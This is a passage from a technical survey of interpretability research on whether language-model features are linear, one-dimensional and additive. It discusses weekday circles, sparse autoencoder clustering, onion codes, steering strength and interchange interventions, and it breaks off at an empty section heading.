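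Engels and colleagues' explanation in words is narrower, because it adds that a and b "cannot be active at the same time", so a must be zero whenever b is not. In a plane, every point would then have to lie on one of two perpendicular lines. Each line meets a circle at most twice, so the two lines can cover at most four of the seven days, and the weekday circle is not a mixture. The dog breeds are still a mixture. With three breeds at the corners of a triangle, for example, one line runs along the base and the other passes through the top corner at right angles to it.

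Neither reading works on noisy data. If every point moves slightly at random in all directions, b is never exactly zero, and even the dog breeds no longer count as a mixture. The classification therefore depends on the index M, which is 86% for the breeds and 29% for the weekdays. Because M is continuous, calling a feature irreducible requires a cutoff. Engels and colleagues did not set one and instead ranked features by their scores.

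The indices M and S can classify several one-dimensional features as a single irreducible feature. In the pentagon of five features from Elhage and colleagues' toy network, suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1. The strip that holds the most points lies along one feature's direction and contains about a quarter of them, so M is as low as for a circle. S is high because no rotation makes the coordinates close to independent. Both measures therefore classify the pentagon as an irreducible two-dimensional feature, even though it consists of five one-dimensional features.

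### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates without choosing a concept first. An autoencoder with only two arrows for a circle would need both for almost every point, and its training penalises using several arrows at once. With more arrows available, it tends to spread them around the circle and use a few neighbouring ones for each point. Neighbouring arrows point in similar directions, so grouping arrows by direction should bring together those that belong to the same circle. In a test with two artificial circles in a ten-dimensional space, the method recovered both almost exactly.

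In GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 of the clusters by eye. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They then calculated both indices for every cluster and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). Weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

The three features chosen by eye all ranked in the top 3%, which supports the indices. But the ranking depends on how the two indices are combined. When Engels and colleagues ranked the clusters on each index separately and combined the positions, weekdays came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. Many clusters with high scores also had no clear interpretation. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a reader's online notes on this work, most GPT-2 clusters had an S below 0.2 and an M above 0.4, so by these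 measures most were close to reducible.

In Mistral 7B, a simpler grouping method gave about 2,700 clusters from layer 8. The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of them and found the weekday and month circles again, but no other feature that was obviously both interpretable and irreducible.

To test each cluster, Engels and colleagues calculated its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its points vary most, ordered from most variation to least. They then projected the cluster onto the planes spanned by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, scored each projection, and averaged the scores. The weekday circle appeared in components 2 and 3. The first component tracked the feature's intensity, which also determined the circle's radius, so they suggested that the whole shape was closer to a cone.

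Scoring a feature's projection onto a plane can make a mixture look irreducible. A one-hot code for the seven days puts them at the corners of a six-dimensional simplex, which is a mixture with M = 86%. But one projection of this simplex onto a plane is a perfect heptagon, with M = 29%, so a test that uses only that projection would classify the mixture as irreducible. The share of variation within the plane distinguishes the simplex from a flat circle. The plane contains one third of the simplex's variation, which is spread equally over six dimensions, and all of the circle's.

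### Arithmetic with days and months

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", using every combination of starting point and duration within one cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
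| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 performs close to chance, although its activations contain both circles. A model can therefore have an irreducible feature without being able to do the arithmetic the feature seems suited to.

For the two larger models, the researchers edited the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They reduced the activations to five principal components, then trained a linear probe to predict the day's position on a circle. To intervene, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. The intervention succeeded if the model favoured the answer for the new day over the original answer.

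The researchers compared the circle intervention with replacing all five components, replacing the whole activation, and setting the whole activation to its average. In early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation and usually better than replacing the five components. The comparison with the five components is biased toward the circle intervention, though, because replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and it could still carry information about the original day. In the circle intervention, averaging removed that information.

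The probe's circle came from labelled examples, so the researchers repeated the intervention with the plane they had found by clustering. At layer 8 of Mistral, the clustered plane was slightly less effective than the ordinary probe, with an average score difference of −2.01 compared with −2.58 (more negative is better). But it transferred better to other layers. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the clustered plane gave −2.32, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect, at 0.029.

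In another test, they moved the activation to points all over the plane, including inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the model uses both coordinates, since a single coordinate cannot determine an angle around the full circle.

Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found the same circles in Llama-3.1-8B but a different calculation. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does the addition at the final token around layer 18, before a circle for the answer appears there in layers 22 to 25.

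Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of an activation from one kind of problem into another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from questions about months into ordinary sums, it gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Rotating around a circle of months would not require the model to distinguish 14 from 2.

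The two findings are compatible if the circle only stores the starting day or month. Engels and colleagues changed that input, so their intervention would succeed whatever calculation followed. Its success therefore does not show that the model does its arithmetic by moving around the circle, which they had tentatively suggested in an appendix.

The addition mechanism also shows that a network can separately compute the parts of a statistically inseparable feature. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents sums with periodic features, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and that separate clusters of neurons compute the different periods. If all last digits are equally common, whether a sum is even is independent of its remainder after division by 5. But the period-10 feature depends on both, so the three features together cannot be separated into independent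 parts. Under the first condition, they would therefore count as one feature.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues noted that the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. Their definition does not require a continuous circle, but they thought continuity would make it more plausible that the circle represents time. Continuity would also lower M from 29% to 22%, as the table shows. There were some hints of continuity in Mistral's clustered features, where "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

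To test for continuity directly, they gave Mistral texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early versions shifted towards Sunday and the late ones towards Tuesday, as we would expect if the circle represented continuous time.

Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubted that they represent the time of day. Clock times such as "3 a.m." produced shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to the hour (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

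The strongest evidence came from an intervention in which Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards its neighbour. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along a direction outside the plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day but does not seem to derive it from the weekday circle.

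They also looked for uncertainty between two days, with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, activations stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the days, but moved inwards by 21 to 27%. In natural text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of this scatter came from the surrounding words, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shared shift left seven separate clusters.

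Seven lines of varying length from a common centre look much like the pentagon of one-dimensional features. They could be seven separate features, one for each day, with only one active at a time. The strength of each would reflect how certain the model is, and the calendar order would determine which directions are neighbours. The plane is still a useful description because it captures that order, but its high S and low M can't show that it is a single feature rather than seven features sharing two dimensions.

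Gupta and colleagues caution that they studied only the weekday circle, and that a concept with seven values is especially likely to have separate states. Colour or temperature might give a different result.

### Why the search found so few features

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria are purely statistical. The indices do not test what the network does with a feature, and they give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility instead of a yes-or-no answer. Under their causal alternative, the representation space, a subspace splits if the network's separate responses to its two parts add up to its response to both together. They set this alternative aside because it would have ruled out an open-ended search.

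They were also unsure why they had found so few interpretable features. They might have failed to recognise some, the clustering might have missed some, most might have more than two dimensions, or there might not be many. Later work has looked at whether the clustering missed features and whether most have more than two dimensions.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the clustering method can split up a single feature because it groups arrows by direction. An autoencoder can represent a curved feature with a few arrows that together span its subspace, and these can be nearly perpendicular. It can also assign different arrows to different stretches of the curve, and those need not point in similar directions either.

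The researchers compared five ways of grouping arrows from Llama-3.1-8B, using the top three arrows for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Grouping by similarity of direction failed to separate the concepts. The two best methods measured how often arrows were active together, and one of them also measured how strongly they excluded each other. The comparison covered only nine arrows, but the method that included exclusion then found a feature nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Engels and colleagues had suggested combining direction with joint activity.

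Bhalla and colleagues use a successor to the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of points on several curved surfaces, each with far fewer dimensions than the layer. They do not require the surfaces to be irreducible, and "far fewer" again sets no specific limit on their dimension. They present this as a model to reason with and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

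*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) looks for features with more dimensions by dividing the whole activation space at once. The method starts with many small perpendicular subspaces and rotates them to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. Close neighbours are more common in a subspace that holds a single variable than in one that combines parts of two unrelated variables, where a neighbour needs similar values of both. If two subspaces still share too much information, the method merges them.

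In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn tested whether replacing one piece of information, such as the previous token, mainly affected a single subspace. They scored this from 0, for an effect spread evenly over all the subspaces, to almost 1, for an effect concentrated in one. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces they made by clustering autoencoder directions, a method adapted from Engels and colleagues, though the clustered subspaces scored higher on two of the five tests before adjustments for subspace size and variance. In the larger model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 dimensions, Huang and Hahn found a 256-dimensional subspace that affected recall of learned facts and a 64-dimensional one that affected copying from the context.

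Huang and Hahn liken each of their subspaces to an irreducible feature, but they group mutually exclusive features together. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't also be Bob, so they treat "Alice" and "Bob" as two values of one variable, which belong in the same subspace. Engels and colleagues intended their mixture condition to split such groups, as in the example of the dog breeds. Both approaches hold that independent features should be separate, but their disagreement about mutually exclusive ones can determine whether a concept with many values, such as the subject of a sentence, counts as one large subspace or many single directions.

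The sizes of 64 and 256 dimensions do not show that these features are irreducible. Huang and Hahn began with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, and their method can merge subspaces but not split them, so it could not have isolated a two-dimensional circle. They also chose the threshold for merging. With a low enough threshold, any remaining dependence would trigger another merger, and merging could continue until one subspace filled the layer.

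## Addition and scaling as the content of linearity

A subspace that grows until it fills the layer is a problem only if the hypothesis is mainly about subspaces. In the 2024 update from Anthropic, Chris Olah replied to Engels and colleagues that what mattered was features behaving linearly in the mathematical sense, and that the number of dimensions had never been the important part. He wrote that most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions, but that researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights, if features did not behave linearly.

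### Rays and angles

Olah uses "linear" to mean that features combine by addition and that changing a feature's intensity scales its vector. In the four-dimensional example, Tuesday contributes (0.62, 0.78) to the first two coordinates. At half intensity it should contribute (0.31, 0.39), so all the intensities of Tuesday lie on one ray from the origin. Lowering the intensity moves every day inwards along its own ray, and the whole circle contracts to zero (or to some other fixed point, since a network can add a constant). Changing the day from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the angle.

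Because scaling changes only a feature's intensity, two meanings can't share a ray. If a network numbered the days from 1 to 7 along a line through the origin, Thursday, at 4, would look the same as Tuesday, at 2, with double the intensity. A line has only two rays, one on each side of the origin, so a one-dimensional feature can have at most two meanings. This rules out projecting activations onto a line and looking up the results in an enormous table. But a second dimension makes such a table possible again, because the point (1, s) has a different angle for every number s on the line, and the table can list angles instead.

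Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was not sure it belonged in the definition. Addition and scaling don't guarantee it, as the three arrows at 120 degrees showed. Neighbouring points on a continuous feature are especially hard to separate because their rays are nearly parallel. Even with seven days on the circle, a probe along Tuesday's ray gives 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday. A network that has to separate neighbouring days more sharply can bend the circle into further dimensions. Olah therefore warned that variation outside the first few principal components may look like noise but be essential to the geometry.

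Each ray of a multidimensional feature behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, so Olah thought that successful probes and successful attempts to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector still support the hypothesis. A multidimensional feature is something like a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none more basic than the rest. Olah suggested using continuity to decide whether it is more natural to speak of one feature or many, for example by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The weekday circle showed little sign of continuity in a test of this kind, since moving an activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted.

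### A code that breaks the scaling rule

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that Olah's conditions exclude. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. A GRU reads one token at a time and carries all its information about earlier tokens in a single state vector. Even the smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

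The researchers first tested whether each position in the sequence had its own subspace. They replaced the part of the state in one position's subspace with the same part of another sequence's state, then checked whether the network swapped only that token. To find the subspaces, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. A position could have any number of dimensions, but each one it had was unavailable to the others, so the nine positions could not each have the whole space.

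They then tried the same with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and finally with what they called an "onion" code. These are the shares of interventions that produced the right sequence:

| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
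| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In an onion code, a token's arrow points the same way wherever the token occurs, and its length gives the position. Suppose there are only two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the three positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a b a" then has the state

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The first coordinate is larger, so the first token is a. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), where the second coordinate is larger, so the next token is b. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final a. The GRUs can subtract each token in turn like this because each token they output becomes their next input.

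The plane holds the complete sequence, so the storage claim is true of it. Addition also holds, because the state is a sum of three contributions. But scaling fails, because the arrow (0.1, 0) means "a in second place" and ten times that arrow means "a in first place" rather than a more intense version of the same thing. Linear readout fails too. As the first coordinate rises from 0 to 1.11, the second token is b, then a, then b again, then a again, so no single threshold separates a from b. The second coordinate doesn't help, since the two coordinates always add up to 1.11. Enlarging the subspace would fix neither failure, because the positions would still share the same directions.

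In the real 64-unit networks, neither a linear probe nor an ordinary non-linear one could decode the whole sequence at once. The probes that succeeded removed one token at a time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks use this "onion" code to save space. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, too many for each to have a well-separated direction in 64 dimensions, while an onion code needs only 30 directions.

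The onion intervention also worked on the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the other two interventions failed in small networks. The subspace search succeeded on control networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input, so the method can work at that scale. The onion intervention also allows each coordinate to shrink at its own rate, so a token's arrows can be less parallel than in the simplified code. Csordás and colleagues say that onion codes suit only sequences that a network recalls in a fixed order, and they did not look for such codes in transformers.

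### Why addition needs at least two features

A single feature that fills the whole space can satisfy both of Olah's rules in any network, as the four-dimensional example showed. With two features in separate subspaces, however, addition makes a prediction. If one feature can take the values a and a′, and the other b and b′, then

h(a′, b) − h(a, b) = h(a′, b′) − h(a, b′).

A given change in one feature must add the same vector whatever the values of the other features. In the example with seven weekdays, two numbers and two tenses, the 28 kinds of sentence could have 28 unrelated activations without this constraint. If the three features' contributions add, nine suitably chosen activations determine the other 19. This holds however many dimensions each feature has, so the prediction doesn't depend on a limit on k.

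### Do features add in language models?

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested addition on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the representations as a sum of three contributions, one each for the subject, verb and object. This sum accounted for over 90% of the variation in three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, and over 60% in three language models. Changing the subject also shifted the representation similarly from sentence to sentence. In one embedding model, the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the same direction.

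A good fit of this kind is evidence for addition but not for scaling. Zhang and McCoy also fitted sums to recurrent networks with 256 units that copied or reversed sequences, and the sums accounted for 94% of the variation on average. But an onion code is also a sum, so it would fit just as well.

Ordinary text gives a less favourable result. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. For each word in each class, they averaged the activations and split the average into four parts:

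overall average + word + class + remainder.

If the noun and verb uses of every word differed by the same vector, the remainder would be zero. In the last layers of six language models, the remainder accounted for 10 to 25% of the variation among these averages, while word class accounted for 4 to 8%. So more of the difference between a word's noun and verb uses was specific to that word than shared by all words. For nouns used as subjects or objects, the remainder was smaller, at 5 to 9%.

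The remainder is not just noise, since the researchers estimated it from two halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common. In the two largest models, they removed the shared noun-verb direction and trained a probe on what was left, and the probe still separated a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90 to 94% accuracy.

A defender of addition can reply that "walk as a verb" is a further feature with its own arrow. That may well be true, since the noun and the verb differ in meaning. But if every combination can have its own feature, the sum fits any activations, and the 28 kinds of sentence again have 28 unrelated arrows. Addition is therefore testable only if someone fixes the list of features first.

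Sometimes there is a good reason to count a combination of features as a feature in its own right. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that described an event between January and March and asked for the month the same distance after May. They varied all three months independently and split each activation into a part for each month and parts for their combinations. Any activations can be split this way, so it matters how large the combined parts are and what they do. Removing the part that depended jointly on the first two months sharply reduced accuracy around layer 15, and removing the part that depended jointly on all three did so from layer 18 onward.

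The activations are therefore not just a sum of three separate months, as expected, since the answer depends on the combination. But the combined parts had a simple structure. In the middle layers, the first part was organised by the interval between the two months, and in later layers the second was organised by the answer. When Arora and colleagues added the difference between the average vectors for two intervals, the model's answer tended to shift by the corresponding number of months. Vectors from similar prompts about hours had much the same effect on months. Although these tests could have failed, the interval and the answer behaved like new features that the model computes and adds to the rest.

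Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) examine how far the list of features is open to choice in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K arrows from a fixed dictionary, and that the arrows are far enough apart for each sum to be separated back into its original arrows. If every set of K features also occurs together in sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary of the same size can represent all the activations with K arrows or fewer per text. Any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K arrows for some texts. For example, a single word "sidewalktree" saves space if trees and sidewalks always appear together, but a tree on its own would then have to be described as "sidewalktree" minus "sidewalk", which takes two words instead of one.

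The theorem gives addition content, but its conditions are strict. Mutually exclusive features, such as "Monday only" and "Tuesday only", don't meet them because they never occur together. The theorem also covers only one-dimensional features, so it doesn't settle whether to group them into higher-dimensional ones.

Peng and colleagues used two embedding models to test the theory's prediction that sparse autoencoders of different sizes will find many of the same features, starting with the most common. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 arrows matched features in all five larger autoencoders, which had up to 131,072 arrows. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This evidence for the theory is indirect, since stable features could have other causes, but it goes against the common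 view that the features depend mostly on the autoencoder's settings.

### Presence and value

Scaling requires a feature to have an intensity, and it isn't always clear what a feature's intensity would be. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is present, and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as latitude, and a linear function can read it.

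Both kinds of feature can produce similar shapes for different reasons. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages. The months are presence-coding features here, and the autoencoder arranged them in a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages.

For value coding, they trained a small network to tell which way one US city lies from another, such as north-west. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network could not have inferred a map from how often cities occurred together. A linear probe trained on some of the cities still recovered the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions for these coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%.

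Whether this map obeys scaling depends on whether we treat location as one feature or two. If the origin is the middle of the map, doubling a city's vector gives a different place, twice as far away in the same direction, rather than a more intense version of the same city. Location therefore breaks the rule that each ray has a single meaning if it is one two-dimensional feature, but follows it if "how far north" and "how far east" are separate one-dimensional features whose intensities are the coordinates.

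Features that code for the presence of something fit Olah's rule more naturally, since a text can be more or less about dogs. A general version of the hypothesis has to specify what intensity means for each feature. Otherwise, a defender could choose whichever meaning makes the scaling claim true.

### Does scaling an arrow scale the concept?

A test of scaling needs a measure of intensity other than the arrow's length. The usual measure is the model's output under steering, which here means adding α times the concept's arrow to an activation.

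Even if an activation obeys scaling perfectly, the probabilities of words need not rise steadily with α. Suppose three possible next words have the scores 4 for "table", 2 + α for "dog" and 2α for "puppy". The scores are linear in α, and the probabilities are:

| α | table | dog | puppy | dog or puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 98% |

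As steering strength increases, the probability of "dog" rises and then falls because "puppy" overtakes it, although the probability of the concept as a whole keeps rising. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified language model, most words of the target concept peak at some strength and then decline, while the probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve. Their experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. A decline in one word's probability is therefore not evidence against scaling.

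The strength of a steering vector is also hard to compare between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that the unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across sizes of Qwen3, with no clear trend. Steerability appeared to increase with model size only because strength was measured in raw units. With better controls, the effect of steering rose with strength and then fell. This fall could mean that scaling stops holding at high strength, or only that a large enough vector disrupts the rest of the activation.

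The effect of steering also varies from text to text. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. This is what addition predicts, and it suggests that only some behaviours come close to having one fixed vector.

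*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the variation without giving up addition. If the arrows for different concepts overlap, adding one concept's arrow also changes other concepts, and the result depends on the mix of concepts in the text. But the paper argues that this mix can't be worked out from the activations that researchers compare, so a failure to steer one particular text would hardly count against the hypothesis.

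If angle carries meaning and length only intensity, changing an activation's length should harm a model's performance less than rotating it. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) tested this on entire activations in Pythia-410M, moving each one the same distance either by changing its length or by rotating it in a random direction. At the smallest distance, rotation damaged next-word prediction 43 times as much as changing the length did. But at a larger distance, changing the length cut accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%.

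An activation's length therefore matters for grammar, which a simple division between meaning and intensity would not suggest. But changing the length changes all the activation's features at once, and the pattern was different in models that normalise their activations in another way, so the result doesn't refute scaling for single features.

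## Excluding other concepts, and testing by intervention

A subspace that fills the layer stores grammatical number, but also the weekday, the tense and every other concept the layer represents. Guerner and colleagues rule out such a subspace by requiring a concept's subspace to contain that concept and little else. This makes a separate limit on dimension less necessary, because a subspace that is too large will contain other concepts and fail the requirement.

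### Four conditions

Any candidate subspace splits an activation into a part inside it and a remainder outside it. Guerner and colleagues set four conditions on the two parts:

- *Encapsulation*: the part inside keeps nearly all of the activation's information about the concept.
- *Erasure*: the remainder has almost no information about the concept.
- *Containment*: for someone who already knows the concept's value, the part inside adds almost nothing about the next word.
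- *Stability*: for the same person, the remainder gives nearly as much information about the next word as the whole activation does.

In the four-dimensional example, the third axis encodes number. If the 28 kinds of sentence are equally common, an activation carries 1 bit of information about number and 3.81 bits about weekday and tense. The table compares four candidates for the number subspace, counting bits about weekday and tense instead of bits about the next word.

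| Candidate | Number, inside | Number, outside | Weekday and tense, inside | Weekday and tense, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The origin alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.81 |
| Axis 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.81 |
| Axes 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.81 |
| Whole space | 1 | 0 | 3.81 | 0 |

The whole space satisfies encapsulation and erasure perfectly but fails containment and stability as badly as possible. The subspace containing only the origin does the reverse. Only axis 3 meets all four conditions.

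The conditions can also fail for every subspace, as they do for the concept "plural or past, but not both". To hold this concept and nothing else, a subspace would have to give the two kinds of "yes" sentence the same projection, and likewise the two kinds of "no" sentence. The "yes" sentences differ by (0, 0, 1, −1) and the "no" sentences by (0, 0, 1, 1), so the subspace would have to be perpendicular to both differences. It would then be perpendicular to axes 3 and 4 and store nothing about the concept. A storage claim with containment added can therefore be false even if k has no limit.

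### Concepts that always occur together

In Guerner and colleagues' example of "walk" and "go", the model uses singular "go" 70% of the time and plural "walk" the other 30%, so the activations occupy just two points in the plane. Erasing all information about number therefore also erases the lemma.

To measure the information as if lemma and number varied independently, Guerner and colleagues pair every lemma coordinate with every number coordinate:

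| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| go | 49% | 21% |
| walk | 21% | 9% |

Both lemmas are now singular 70% of the time, so the lemma axis carries no information about number, and removing the number axis alone is enough to erase number.

Half of these combinations never occur in the model's own text, so we have to determine the number of the next verb from what the model would write if given the mixed activation. Suppose the activation combines the lemma coordinate of "walk" with the singular number coordinate. If the model writes "walks", it gets number from the vertical axis. If it writes "walk", it gets number from the lemma, and the vertical axis is the wrong subspace. The original two points are consistent with both possibilities.

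This procedure also deals with the enormous lookup table that made storage claims nearly empty at k = 1. An activation's projection onto almost any line identifies the whole text, but here that matters only if replacing the projection changes what the model writes. A drawback is that the measure depends on how the model behaves in states it may never normally reach. Guerner and colleagues accept that real concepts are probably never independent of everything else. They wanted a measure on which the correct subspace would score best.

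### Results for verbal number

Calculating these quantities exactly is infeasible, so Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a subspace instead of searching for the one that maximises them. For a concept with two values, this subspace is a line. They then estimated how well the subspace met each condition, with 1 as the ideal score. The last row follows from the definitions.

| | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
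|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verbal number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Average over all concepts and models | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Whole space | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The averages include grammatical gender in French and opinions about food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews. (A score can exceed 1 because it divides an estimate from mixed activations by one from ordinary activations.)

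Removing the line for number did little damage to other information, but the line held only about half of the information about number. Guerner and colleagues give two possible explanations. Correlations in the data may have led LEACE to a slightly wrong line, and a better one might hold all the information. Alternatively, the models may encode number partly in a non-linear way, which no line could fully capture. The scores therefore don't show whether one dimension is enough. The average containment score was 0.77, so a single line still carried nearly a quarter as much other information about the next word as the whole activation did. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations between the concepts and other features.

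Guerner and colleagues also tried to control the model's choice of verb by replacing the part of an activation along the line for grammatical number with the same part from a text that called for the other number. Both models then rated the verb form for the new number as more likely almost as often as they had originally rated the correct form as more likely. The same method failed for French gender. Guerner and colleagues infer from the success with number that controlling a concept doesn't require finding exactly the right direction. Successful control is therefore weak evidence that a subspace meets the four conditions.

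### Swapping part of an activation

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, replaces part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and lets the base run finish.

Let the base be "The dog barks on Tuesday" and the source "The dogs barked on Friday". In the four-dimensional example, copying different subspaces gives the activations of these sentences:

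| Copied subspace | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| Axis 3 | The dogs bark on Tuesday |
| Axes 3 and 4 | The dogs barked on Tuesday |
| Whole space | The dogs barked on Friday |

All three swaps make the subject plural, so a researcher who checked only grammatical number would count them all as successes. Copying the whole activation would always pass this test. The swap is informative only if the researcher also checks that the tense and the day stay the same.

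*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, the standard method for finding a subspace to swap. The method starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses, including the intermediate values it computes. Earlier methods looked for a separate group of neurons for each value, whereas distributed alignment search rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back.

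Their toy example shows why the rotation matters. A small network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It first rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons holds a blend of both. It then outputs "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

1. The base input (0, 1) gives the neurons (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28).
2. Copying the first neuron from the source gives (0.60, 0.94). These add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false", although the first input should now count as 1.
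3. Undoing the rotation recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), and after rotating back the network answers "true".

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so the method learns it by gradient descent, adjusting it to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The share of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

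Geiger and colleagues applied this method to a network that decides whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ, written (w = x) = (y = z). The method found subspaces for "w = x" and "y = z" with 100% accuracy. This test does exclude the whole space, because the correct answer depends on the source's first pair and the base's second pair. Copying the entire activation would also copy the source's information about its second pair, giving the wrong answer whenever the two inputs differed on whether y = z.

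In a second task, a subspace reached 100% accuracy even though it held more than its concept. The task was for a language model to determine whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, and the proposed intermediate value was whether the first word implied the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". The subspace split into two parts that each identified one of the words, so copying both parts also copied the relation between the words. The subspaces for "w = x" and "y = z" did not split into the separate objects in this way.

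*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced the manual search for a suitable dimension k with a learned mask, which gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of it to copy. The subspaces also limit one another, but only when an algorithm has several intermediate values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one subspace for each value, perpendicular to the others, plus a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

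### Changing one attribute and sparing the rest

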